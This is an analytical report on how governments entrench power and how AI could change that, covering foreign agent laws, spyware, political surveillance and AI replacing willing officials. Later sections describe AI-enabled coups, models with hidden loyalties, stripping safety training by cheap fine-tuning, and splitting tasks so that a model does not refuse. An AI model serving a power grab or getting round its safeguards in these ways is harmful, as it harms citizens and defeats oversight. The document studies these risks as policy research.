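Foreign governments do interfere in elections. Moldovan police said in 2024 that a network run from Russia had bribed more than 130,000 people to influence that autumn's votes. Citizens have a reasonable interest in knowing who pays for political work, and Australia and Britain have set up registers of foreign influence. In the Hungarian case, the EU court accepted that transparency about funding can be a legitimate aim, but objected that Hungary treated all foreign support for civil society groups as suspect. Georgia's government says its 2024 law restricts nobody's activities and requires only registration and a declaration each January, according to *Закон "О прозрачности иностранного влияния"* (2026) by Sputnik Georgia, a Russian state outlet.

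A narrow version of that law, which covered paid political work and used a neutral label, would be hard to object to. But the Georgian government refused to approve a British embassy project to support four organisations that monitored the 2025 municipal elections. The law had required the embassy to ask for approval, so the government already knew who was paying and for what. The aim of disclosure therefore cannot explain the refusal, though a wish for fewer observers would. Nor does that aim explain a 30 per cent tax, or a Russian register on which hardly any of the new names have foreign funding. A register is also a poor defence against covert interference, since people who smuggle in cash to buy votes are unlikely to declare it.

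### The effect on organisations

Human Rights Watch reports that of 114 community organisations active in Georgia in 2024, only 37 were still operating in 2025. It also cites an unpublished study by the Social Justice Center, a Georgian group, which interviewed 100 civil society representatives in late 2025. The study found that 96 per cent of the organisations had acute financial difficulties and 94 per cent had reduced their activities.

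These numbers cannot isolate the effect of the laws, because neither has a comparison group and the United States, one of Georgia's largest donors, froze most of its foreign aid in January 2025. The foreign agent laws may also have mattered less than other measures. By February 2026 the authorities had fined no group for refusing to register under the 2024 law, but they had frozen the bank accounts of 12 groups in a criminal investigation. One of those groups had enough money to operate until the end of 2026 but could not access it.

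Cross-country research offers some evidence that such laws reduce funding. In a 2018 study of 134 aid-receiving countries from 1993 to 2012, the political scientists Kendra Dupuy and Aseem Prakash estimated that aid from other governments fell by 32 per cent in the years after a country restricted foreign money for non-governmental groups. Some of that decline may have other causes, because countries that adopt such laws may also be becoming more repressive in other ways that deter donors.

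Dupuy, Prakash and James Ron had earlier used interviews to study Ethiopia, where a 2009 law barred groups with more than 10 per cent foreign funding from human rights work. Most local human rights groups disappeared, and many of the survivors changed their names or moved to safer subjects. Most "briefcase" organisations, which existed mainly to collect grants, also disappeared, so the government's complaint about sham charities had some basis. Tysiachniouk, Tulaeva and Henry (2018) found in *Civil Society under the Law 'On Foreign Agents'* that Russian environmental groups also had to find new sources of money and change their international networks. Counting surviving organisations would understate the effect of such laws, because the count would include groups that had stopped criticising the government.

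### Automated enforcement of vague laws

Governments can enforce a precise rule against thousands of groups without powerful AI. In 2015 India's home ministry cancelled nearly 9,000 registrations at once because the groups had not filed annual returns, which a clerk can check with a spreadsheet. A vague rule takes more labour to enforce, because someone has to read what each group has published and decide whether it is "political". Suppose an inspector needs three days to go through one organisation's accounts and publications. Georgia has 3,987 active non-commercial organisations, so reviewing them all would take 54 inspectors a full year. If software did the reading and an inspector spent two hours checking each result, five inspectors could do it in the same time.

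That saving is conjecture, but some of the technology it would require exists. Russia's media regulator has used software called Oculus since 2023 to search images and videos for banned content. In its August 2026 notice, the justice ministry's reasons for listing people as foreign agents were mostly things they had posted or shared, which software can search for at very low cost. Deciding whether someone is "under foreign influence" is harder, but a ministry that wins every case in court does not need to make that decision accurately.

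AI could help governments enforce these laws more completely by finding a violation in almost every group's records. In Russia, sharing a listed agent's material can help justify listing the person who shared it, so each new listing creates more potential targets. The register had 962 names in June 2026, not counting those removed. If each had 100 people regularly sharing their material, with no overlap, 96,200 people would be at risk of being listed. The ministry would need more than four centuries to list them all at the 2025 rate of 219 a year, but software could prepare the files in days.

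But a government may not want to punish everyone. A label loses some of its stigma when 100,000 people carry it, and a vague law applied equally would also catch churches, sports clubs and business associations that support the government. Georgia's restraint does not seem to result from a shortage of staff, because officials hardly need AI to fine known groups that refuse to register. A government is more likely to use AI to search everybody's records and then prosecute only its opponents. Small critical groups could then no longer rely on being overlooked, and many might stop political work before officials contacted them.

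Small groups could also use AI to comply with these laws. A charity with two employees could have it sort payments, draft the yearly declaration and check posts for a missing label, which might save the cost of an accountant. This too is conjecture. AI would help most under Hungary's 2017 rules, where the burden was mainly disclosure. It would not reduce El Salvador's tax or get a Georgian grant approved, and it would not have solved the disability group's problem with its beneficiaries' medical data.

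AI would do little to make the laws harder to repeal. To abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office, Hungary's new parliament first had to amend the constitution, because Fidesz had written the Office into it, but Tisza had the required two-thirds majority. The abolition law dismisses the Office's staff and transfers its assets, but not its functions, to the justice ministry, according to Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026). Reviving organisations that have closed takes longer than repealing a law, because they have to find donors and staff again. If AI enabled a government to close hundreds of small groups rather than a few prominent ones, its successor would have far more to rebuild.

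## Spyware and the identification of opponents

A foreign agent register lists groups and people the government has already noticed. To act against less visible opponents, a government first has to identify them. Commercial spyware, software for breaking into phones that private firms sell to governments, gives it detailed information about a few people, while a list of petition signers gives it one fact about millions. Governments have mostly had to choose between detail and the number of people covered, because somebody has to read what the surveillance collects.

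### What spyware provides and what it costs

The best-known spyware is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. Experts at Poland's Internal Security Agency examined the system Poland had bought, and Antena 3's *Scandalul Pegasus în Polonia* (2026) reports that it could collect messages, emails, calls, photographs, contacts and location data, and could switch on a phone's microphone and camera. Encrypted messaging apps offer little protection, because the spyware reads the messages on the phone itself.

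NSO prices its licences partly by how many phones a customer can monitor at once. An NSO executive told a US court that the standard price for European governments between 2018 and 2020 was $7 million for 15 phones, according to The Jerusalem Post. Monitoring phones abroad cost another $1 million or $2 million. The Record gives a similar figure of up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence. At $7 million a year, each of the 15 places costs about $467,000, but the customer can move a place to a new phone. A customer that moved all 15 every month could monitor 180 people in a year for about $39,000 each.

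Governments do not publish what they spend on analysing the material, but a rough calculation suggests why analysis limits how many people they can monitor. If each target talks for three hours a day, 15 phones produce 45 hours of speech a day, enough to occupy six full-time listeners before anyone reads a message. Ten thousand phones would need about 4,000 listeners on duty every day. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, tried to monitor a whole population using human labour. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees, one for every 180 inhabitants, and even more informants.

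### Poland's 578 targets

More is known about Poland than about most elected governments that used spyware, because the government that bought it lost power and its successors opened the files. Law and Justice bought the Pegasus spyware in 2017 and lost power in 2023. TVN24's *Prosecutor General* gives the official count of 578 targets between 2017 and 2022, with a peak of 162 in 2021. Three agencies used the software, and elected officials were among the targets, according to The Independent.

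One target was Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's campaign in the 2019 parliamentary election. State television broadcast altered versions of his text messages during the campaign. Another was Roman Giertych, the lawyer of Donald Tusk, who is now prime minister. There is no public evidence that the spyware infected Tusk's own phone, but recordings of his conversations with Giertych later reached the press. The agencies could therefore listen to more people than the figure of 578 suggests.

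Law and Justice says it used Pegasus lawfully against suspected criminals, and that a court approved every use. Many of the 578 targets may well have been suspects. According to Infokava's *Tusk says Poland's previous government wiretapped him with Pegasus*, prosecutors had identified 44 injured parties by December 2026, equal to less than 8 per cent of the number of targets. But court approval is a weak safeguard when judges hear only from the agency that wants the surveillance. And a campaign manager's phone contains his party's plans, which the agency can see even if it is looking for something else.

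A parliamentary commission presented its final report in December 2026. It named four people as politically responsible, including former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro, and sent prosecutors 11 notices of possible crimes. TASR's *Komisia pre kauzu Pegasus podala 11 trestných oznámení* reports that the police warned in 2017 that using Pegasus did not comply with Polish law.

Prosecutors have nine suspects. They charged a former deputy minister over 25 million zlotys (about $7 million) from a crime victims' fund that was spent on Pegasus spyware. 444's *Lengyelországban volt titkosszolgálati vezetők ellen emeltek vádat a Pegasus kémszoftver bevetése miatt* (2026) reports that in February 2026 they also charged two former intelligence chiefs with approving Pegasus although it lacked security accreditation, and that both men deny the charges. These cases allege misuse of money and breaches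 of procedure, which are easier to prove than a political motive for choosing a target.

Law and Justice's earlier capture of the Constitutional Tribunal has complicated the inquiry. Ziobro calls the commission unlawful, citing a 2024 ruling by the Tribunal, according to Népszava's *A Pegasus-bizottság ügyészségi bejelentést tett Zbigniew Ziobro volt igazságügyi miniszter ellen*. The Tribunal's current president, Bogdan Święczkowski, is another of the four people the commission named, and prosecutors have asked for his immunity to be lifted.

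Prosecutors said in October 2026 that the material had also passed through servers outside Poland and that NSO had technical access to it. In December, Tusk claimed that NSO's owner had "full access" to the information. Investigators have not publicly established whether the company ever used that access, according to Antena 3's *Donald Tusk spune că israelienii din spatele programului spion „Pegasus” au avut* (2026).

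### Spyware under other elected governments

The figures for other countries come from different kinds of evidence. In 2021 the Pegasus Project, a group of news organisations, obtained a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers. A number on the list may have interested an NSO client, but being listed does not prove that anyone hacked the phone. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, looks for traces of infection on the phones themselves. Its counts are more reliable, but they miss people whose phones were never tested.

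About 300 of the leaked numbers were Hungarian. A Fidesz committee chairman admitted that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus, and in 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that the uses it had examined were lawful. After Fidesz lost power, the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, said an internal review had found that the domestic security service monitored government critics and opposition representatives without justification. Fakti's *Magyar* quotes him as saying that the service watched his family and the organisers of Tisza's demonstrations. He did not specify that the service used spyware, and the review was still secret in early December 2026. Digi24's *Peter Magyar* (2026) reports that representatives of the former government deny political abuse and cite counter-intelligence and national security. Magyar stands to gain from the accusation, but part of it matches what a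 police captain had disclosed before the election.

The table covers seven other countries.

| Country | Targets, and who identified them | Government's answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 87 people (data protection authority) | Admitted an ordinary wiretap of an opposition leader, denied using the spyware Predator | The intelligence chief resigned in 2022. A prosecutor cleared state agencies in 2024. A court convicted four people linked to Predator's sale in 2026. |
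| Spain | At least 65 people (Citizen Lab) | Admitted monitoring 18 of them with court approval | The government dismissed its intelligence chief in 2022. |
| Mexico | About 15,000 numbers on the leaked list (Pegasus Project) | President López Obrador denied spying on opponents | In 2024 a court acquitted a man accused of spying on a journalist under the previous government. |
| India | About 300 numbers on the leaked list (Pegasus Project) | Neither confirmed nor denied using Pegasus | Experts for the Supreme Court found malware on five of 29 phones in 2022, but could not confirm it was Pegasus. |
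| El Salvador | 35 people (Citizen Lab and Access Now, a digital rights group) | Denied being a client of NSO | A US appeals court revived a lawsuit by journalists against NSO in 2025. |
| Serbia | Several activists and journalists (Amnesty International) | The intelligence agency dismissed the findings | The company whose tools police had used to unlock phones cut off some Serbian customers in 2025. |
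| Italy | Seven phone numbers (WhatsApp) | Admitted monitoring activists, denied targeting a journalist | A parliamentary committee accepted this account in 2025. The supplier's contract ended. |

The use of spyware alone does not show that a government is entrenching itself, since it has also been used in Spain and Italy, which are democracies with strong oppositions. El Salvador fits the pattern of entrenchment better, because 22 of the 35 targets there worked for El Faro, a news site critical of the government. Most of the penalties in the table fell on companies and officials, and few fell on the politicians who stood to benefit.

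Technology companies have sometimes been a stronger check on spyware than domestic courts. In 2019, Pegasus users attacked 1,223 WhatsApp accounts in 51 countries within about two months (Šturmová 2025, *Pegasus Spyware Targeted Over 1,200 WhatsApp Users, Court Documents Show*). WhatsApp's owner, Meta, sued Pegasus's maker, NSO Group, and a California jury awarded Meta $167 million in punitive damages in 2025 (The Record, *Jury orders NSO Group to pay $168 million to WhatsApp*). The judge later cut the award to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again.

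### Lists of opponents and supporters

A government can identify its opponents without spyware if they have to sign their names. From late 2002 to the end of 2003, more than 4.7 million Venezuelans signed at least one of three petitions for a vote on removing Hugo Chávez. A pro-government legislator, Luis Tascón, put the signers' names on his website, supposedly so that people could check whether the opposition had forged their signatures. A billboard in Caracas carried a more direct message, "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not."

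*The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) describes a program called Maisanta, which appeared in 2004 and covered all 12.4 million registered voters. Anyone who typed in an identity card number could see whether its holder had signed the third petition, along with the person's address, birth date and participation in several social programmes. Its makers had therefore linked the electoral roll to welfare records. After Chávez won the recall referendum in August 2004, the program spread through the public sector.

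Hsieh and colleagues (2011) measured the effect by matching voters to the national household survey by district, birth date and sex. Signers' earnings and employment moved in parallel with those of other people until 2004. Signers' earnings then fell by an estimated 5 per cent and their employment rate by an estimated 1.3 percentage points.

Signers were better educated than average, but non-signers who had similar schooling or worked in the same sectors suffered no clear loss, so a downturn affecting such workers is unlikely to explain the signers' losses. In the working paper's estimates, people who signed the third petition lost about 9 per cent of their earnings, while those who signed only the earlier ones had no measurable loss. Both groups' names had been on the internet at some point, but Maisanta marked only the signers of the third petition, which strongly suggests that officials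 and employers used the program to punish people.

The working paper also models the choice to sign. Let T be the value a person places on expressing opposition to the president, π the chance that he stays in office, and P the penalty if he does. If one signature cannot change the result, a person signs when

T > πP

A government can therefore discourage opposition without punishing everyone. A credible threat raises P, and people with milder objections stop signing.

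Fidesz built lists of its supporters, known as "Kubatov lists" after the party's mobilisation chief, Gábor Kubatov. *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* (Ésik, 2026) describes them as part of a machine that also relied on patronage and pressure from rural mayors, and that brought out 2.8 million voters in 2022. Such a list also helps a party identify who does not support it. The government also used state records for campaigning. Human Rights Watch found in 2022 that people received campaign messages at the addresses they had given when registering for a Covid vaccine.

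The lists still worked in 2026, when Fidesz kept most of its base. But the party could not use them to detect opposition among citizens who had never voted or who hid their opinions. Ésik writes that rural opponents discussed politics only with people they trusted.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The strongest evidence on whether AI helps a government suppress opposition comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined news records of unrest with government contracts, including 28,023 public-security contracts with facial-recognition firms. ScienceBlog puts the number of unrest events at 9,267 between 2014 and 2020. For each prefecture (a unit below the province), the main comparison is

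AIᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = β × Unrestᵢₜ + controls

where AIᵢ,ₜ₊₁ is the amount of facial recognition, per inhabitant, that public security agencies in prefecture i bought in the quarter after the unrest. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation led to about 0.20 standard deviations more purchases. Most of the increase followed the unrest rather than preceding it.

Measuring the effect on later unrest was harder, because police buy more of the technology where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest. Weather that usually led to unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, did not reduce the weather's effect. Security agencies that bought more facial recognition also hired fewer police afterwards and shifted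 towards skilled desk jobs.

These results may not carry over to competitive authoritarian regimes. Chinese police can detain a protester they have identified without worrying about an independent court or an opposition newspaper. In a competitive regime, people who stay away from a protest can still vote against the government, and the surveillance itself may anger them. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed Pride marches to be banned and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Budapest Pride that June drew well over 100,000 people, a record, and police then said they would not penalise those who attended. A single march proves little, but it suggests that identification deters people less when too many take part for the government to punish them all.

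### Six AI systems compared

Newer work extends the evidence beyond China but does not measure effects. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems:

- Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States
- police vans with live facial recognition in Britain
- SlimmeCheck, a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam
- Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify targets in Gaza
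- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in China's Xinjiang region
- Sfera, a facial-recognition system in the Moscow metro

For each one they used audits, procurement notices, leaked material and journalism to trace ten stages, from the original idea to its current use.

Researchers found six recurring features: heavy reliance on automated output, the merging of large databases, the use of civilian records for policing or war, gaps in regulation, users who ignore the rules, and harm to protected groups. Sfera is the clearest example of civilian technology that police turned against opponents. The city presented it as a way to modernise fare payment, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting. Some people who had protested before said police had arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun.

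Sania and colleagues expected the features to differ by type of regime, but found them in democracies and autocracies alike. Six cases are too few to establish how common the features are. The study also looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices, leaving those that restrain them for later work, which makes it less surprising that it found some in every country. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, notes that some differences remain. Pre-emptive repression appeared in the Russian and Chinese systems, while safeguards that existed mainly on paper were more of a problem in the American and Israeli ones. Officials formally dismantled only Amsterdam's system, after published tests found that it was biased and performed worse than the existing process.

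The surveillance system in Xinjiang collected data with advanced cameras but selected people for detention with simple rules. Crude software is enough for a government that does not mind detaining the wrong people, so better AI would make the most difference to a government that wants to punish only its intended targets.

### From selected targets to whole populations

AI would make surveillance easier mainly by reducing the work of analysing what is collected. In 2023 OpenAI charged $0.36 to transcribe an hour of speech. At that price, transcribing everything from the 10,000 phones in the earlier example would cost about $3.9 million a year, a little over half of NSO's standard price for 15 phones. A language model could then summarise the conversations and pass on only those that mentioned, say, a planned demonstration. Analysts would still have to check its output for mistakes, and the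 company running the model might refuse the work, but the government would no longer need 4,000 listeners.

Even with cheap AI analysis, spyware would be too expensive to put on every phone, because monitoring 10,000 phones at a time would cost about $4.7 billion at NSO's price. The analysis would be more useful for records a government already holds or can demand, such as camera footage, phone locations, tax files and public posts. Maisanta linked two kinds of record and gave one political fact about each person. AI that linked many more kinds could estimate the politics of people who had never signed a petition.

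That would make identification more complete. Suppose police can identify a fraction q of the people who attend a rally. The condition for attending becomes T > πqP. If cameras and phone records raise q from 2 per cent to 90 per cent, the expected penalty rises 45-fold, even if the punishment stays the same. A government could then deter people with a penalty as mild as a lost promotion, which attracts much less attention than a prison sentence. This assumes that it can still punish the people it identifies, which Hungary's police chose not to do after Pride. The effect would therefore be strongest on small acts of opposition, such as helping a candidate in a village or giving a journalist a document. People who keep their views out of every record, like Ésik's rural voters, would still be hard to find.

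AI could also help overseers check how surveillance is used. American police have to record why they search Flock's number-plate data, but the reasons they give are often too vague for a useful audit. A regulator could use AI to compare every entry with the case file. The regulator would need legal access to both, which an entrenched government is unlikely to grant.

Venezuela's list shows how hard such information is to withdraw. The signers' names disappeared from the official websites after the 2004 referendum, and Chávez told officials in April 2005 to bury the list, yet signers' earnings were still lower in 2005 and 2006. Political profiles made by AI would be harder to get rid of, because the state needs the tax, health and transport records they are built from. If one government deleted every profile, a later one could rebuild them within days unless those records were kept separate.

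## Whether AI would remove the need for willing officials

A list of opponents is of little use to a government unless somebody acts on it. In Venezuela, officials and employers had to look people up and punish them, and in Poland intelligence officers had to go through what the spyware collected. Several writers on AI argue that this dependence on people has always limited rulers, and that AI could end it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

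1. Entrenchment needs many people to carry it out.
2. Some of those people refuse, delay or leak.
3. Their resistance limits what an incumbent can do.
4. AI could do their work.
5. The AI would obey the incumbent.
6. Therefore, AI would remove the limit.

A government clearly needs many people to revise a voter roll or inspect thousands of associations. That need is much less clear for a court-packing law, which depends on legislators' votes, so the argument is mainly about administration, policing and intelligence.

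### Officials who refused and officials who complied

In September 1972, Richard Nixon's White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of several hundred people to investigate. They were staff and donors of Nixon's Democratic opponent, George McGovern. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and he locked the list in his safe. Nixon won re-election two months later with 61 per cent of the vote. The following year he ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out the order, but the next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor the same evening. The public outcry pushed Congress towards impeachment.

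A recent case comes from Hungary, where Bence Szabó was a police captain in the cybercrime department of the National Bureau of Investigation. His section mostly worked on child pornography, and in July 2025 it received a tip that two men planned to film minors with a hidden camera. The Constitution Protection Office, a domestic secret service under Viktor Orbán's minister Antal Rogán, also drew the police's attention to the tip. Officers searched the homes of the men, aged 19 and 38, and discovered that both were IT specialists connected to the opposition party Tisza. They seized dozens of storage devices, which contained no child pornography but did contain screenshots of messages from somebody using the name Henry. He had tried to recruit the younger man for a secret operation against Tisza and asked for access to the party's computer systems. The two men had apparently been trying to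 expose Henry, and had hidden a tiny camera in a belt.

Szabó said that his superiors, under pressure from the secret service, stopped officers from investigating Henry and kept the officers' findings out of the official file. 444's *Hogy lehet az, hogy egy magyar titkosszolgálat egy pártot be akar dönteni?* (2026) reports that several officers then began a "shadow investigation", preparing the documents a proper inquiry would have needed. They did this partly to protect themselves and partly to be ready if their superiors relented. Szabó later gave an interview to the investigative site Direkt36, which published its first article on the case on 24 March 2026, less than three weeks before the election. Within a day, police searched his workstation and home, and prosecutors questioned him as a suspect for abuse of office. Lidovky.cz's *Policista promluvil o tajné akci proti opozici* reports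 that the video of his interview soon had more than two million views, in a country of under ten million people, and that a collection for his legal costs raised many times its target.

The officers were convinced that a secret service was behind Henry and suspected the Constitution Protection Office, but they had no direct evidence, according to Népszava's *Nyilvánosság elé állt a Tisza Párt bedöntésére irányuló titkos műveletet ismerő nyomozó*. The Office said it had watched the two men for counter-intelligence reasons, and Orbán's government blamed Ukrainian agents. After Tisza won, the authorities dropped the case against Szabó, and in June he rejoined the police as a major, as Népszava's *Szabó Bence őrnagyként tért vissza a rendőrséghez* (2026) reports.

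Many other officials had complied. Szabó's superiors blocked the inquiry. When his section found no crime, another department of the Bureau made the two IT specialists suspects over the belt, according to Népszava's *Az Orbán-kormány bárányai hallgatnak, a hatóságok villámgyorsak voltak*. Other police officers searched a colleague's home within hours. Poland's intelligence chiefs approved the use of Pegasus, and local election officers in India signed tens of thousands of software-generated notices.

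So resistance limits incumbents, but less than the argument suggests, because an incumbent can usually find somebody else to carry out an order. Refusal delays the order and makes it more likely to become public, which matters most shortly before an election. Nobody has established whether Szabó's interview changed many votes, and Tisza's 14-point margin suggests the party would have won without him.

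With AI, the operation against Tisza might have needed fewer people who could turn against it. Software that could break into the party's systems would have removed the need for an insider such as the 19-year-old. A program searching the seized devices for child pornography would have reported finding none, and would not have kept a private file on Henry. But somebody would still have had to search the homes.

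### Replacing officials and supervising them

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace willing officials. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose loyalty they have to earn and keep. An AI workforce could be loyal to one leader from the start. A leader who took power with human help could then replace those supporters with AI too.

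Forethought considers AI that surpasses the best human experts and can also control robots, which is far more capable than AI that can only do desk work. One of its scenarios is close to entrenchment by an elected incumbent. A popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch and will put presidential directives first, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, and the president replaces them with the AI. The courts let the plan proceed under pressure from the president. In this scenario, the president can do without willing officials after another check has failed, since an independent court could have stopped the plan. Forethought also expects pressure to make government AI follow the law, but it worries that leaders have reasons to want these systems to be personally loyal and often have the authority to demand it.

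Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, relies on much weaker assumptions. A law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, he argues that systems that exist now, or will exist within a few years, could expand the American president's power through five mechanisms:

- **Emergency powers.** AI-enabled attacks could give presidents lasting grounds to claim powers meant for short crises.
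- **Perfect enforcement.** Agencies could detect and act on every violation of a law, where limited staff once forced them to choose.
- **Information dominance.** A president could flood public debate with personalised messages, which American free-speech law does not restrict.
- **The "double black box".** Secrecy rules could hide national security systems that even their designers cannot explain.
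- **Control of the bureaucracy.** A model trained on the president's preferences could shape decisions at every level of government.

Control of the bureaucracy most directly affects whether an incumbent needs willing officials. Rozenshtein says that civil servants have had great autonomy in practice because nobody can supervise millions of employees. Perfect enforcement would also stop officials from quietly resisting by leaving a file at the bottom of the pile. But, as with foreign agent laws, an incumbent gains little from enforcing every law equally.

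Rozenshtein imagines a "TrumpGPT" that a junior Treasury employee could consult to make sure an email fits the president's wishes. In a reply, *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) thinks a single model in the Oval Office would add more to the president's power. Separate AI agents, each covering a subject or a task such as legal analysis, would read the government's classified and unclassified data and pass their conclusions up to the president.

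These models would weaken different kinds of resistance. A proxy at every desk would make it harder for officials to delay an order or interpret it narrowly, while a central model would make it harder for them to keep inconvenient facts from the president. In both cases officials remain and can still refuse or leak. A proxy at every desk would also give thousands of potential leakers a record of the president's wishes. The central model has another weakness. DiNapoli warns that AI systems tend to flatter their users, which could create an echo chamber at the top of government. Fidesz's leaders had that problem without AI when they came to believe their own media.

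Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a 2026 research agenda by the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Alan Rozenshtein and Christoph Winter, considers what happens if AI agents replace officials. American civil servants have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, may face prosecution under a later president if they comply, and have consciences. An AI agent would by default have none of these reasons to refuse. It also wouldn't leak, because engineers would have to build it to protect secrets. Leaks exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

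The number of people who know about an abuse affects the chance of a leak. If n people know and each independently has a probability p of disclosing it, the chance that it stays secret is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Rozenshtein reports that in Project Maven, a Pentagon system for analysing video, 20 people using AI do work that once took 2,000. Suppose each person has a one in a thousand chance of leaking a secret. Then 2,000 people would keep it about 14 per cent of the time, and 20 would keep it 98 per cent of the time. Real officials influence one another, so their decisions are not independent, and an incumbent would try to keep the 20 most loyal. But each of the 20 would know far more than a clerk who saw one file, so a single leak could reveal the whole operation.

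O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, who do not oppose AI in government, ask whether designers could build systems that automatically report abuses to Congress or comply with court orders. Such a system could be a more dependable check than human officials, most of whom never report anything. Its value would depend on who received the reports. An incumbent whose party controls the legislature may also control the committees that read them, so the opposition would need the same access.

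### Models that refuse

Some developers already train their models to refuse. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a "constitution" describing how its Claude models should behave. Like Forethought, Anthropic argues that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the help of many people, and it wants Claude to refuse as a soldier or an employee might. The constitution rules out any help with attempts to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, Claude should consider whether the person gaining power is using a fair process, remains subject to courts and elections, and acts openly. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance, or eroding participation in civic life.

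In 2025, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a standard called "law-following AI", under which developers would design agents to refuse orders that break a broad set of laws, even when the order comes from a government. Its advantage is that voters' representatives make the rules, rather than a company. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide what the law means. When Honduras's packed court declared the ban on presidential re-election inapplicable, a law-following system would have had to treat the president's candidacy as legal unless its designers had told it to distrust that court.

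A government could also remove a model's refusals. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Companies can monitor such retraining on their own servers, but they cannot stop a government that has downloaded an openly available model. An official could also avoid refusals by dividing an operation into harmless-looking tasks. A request to match two lists of names, for example, does not reveal whether the purpose is to clean a voter roll or to punish people who signed a petition. Human clerks face the same problem, though they may learn the purpose from gossip or newspapers.

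Unreliable systems are a problem for an incumbent as well as for the public. At a court hearing in May 2026, one American judge called Claude "unpredictable" and another called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If a system sometimes misread its instructions or sent a file to the wrong person, an incumbent running a covert operation would keep people to check its work. The incumbent also could not easily tell whether the system was loyal. Forethought warns that AI could have secret loyalties that are very hard to detect, and a president who buys a model from a private company faces that risk too.

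### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

The best test so far of whether an AI supplier's refusal holds is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

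The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a meeting on 24 February 2026 at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

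Two courts have reached different conclusions, partly because the department made two designations under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic an injunction on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising the government's views, although the department was free to choose another supplier.

A federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote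 in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

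Anthropic did not give way. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November. It also had some bargaining power, since the department kept pursuing a contract with it immediately after the blacklisting. A supplier that refuses deprives the government of more labour than an official who resigns, because the supplier's system does the work of many people.

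But the government could buy from other companies. If it needs only one capable model, it can pass over any supplier that refuses, as Montesinos could pass over the more expensive members of Peru's Congress. Forethought recommends that governments buy from several independent suppliers, so that nobody can seize power through a single compromised system. That is sensible protection against secret loyalties, but it also lets an incumbent give the work to whichever supplier objects least. Refusal is therefore a strong check only if most of the capable suppliers refuse the same things. There is some sign that they might, since OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also bar mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

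These limits may be weaker in practice than they appear. Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions on the department existed only in the contract, and that the company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. The dispute shows that a company will sometimes defend its terms even when the consequences for it are severe, but it offers little evidence on whether a model would refuse an official who ignored those terms. Katsas's reasoning may also discourage companies from training such refusals into government models, since the majority treated Claude's built-in restrictions as evidence of risk.

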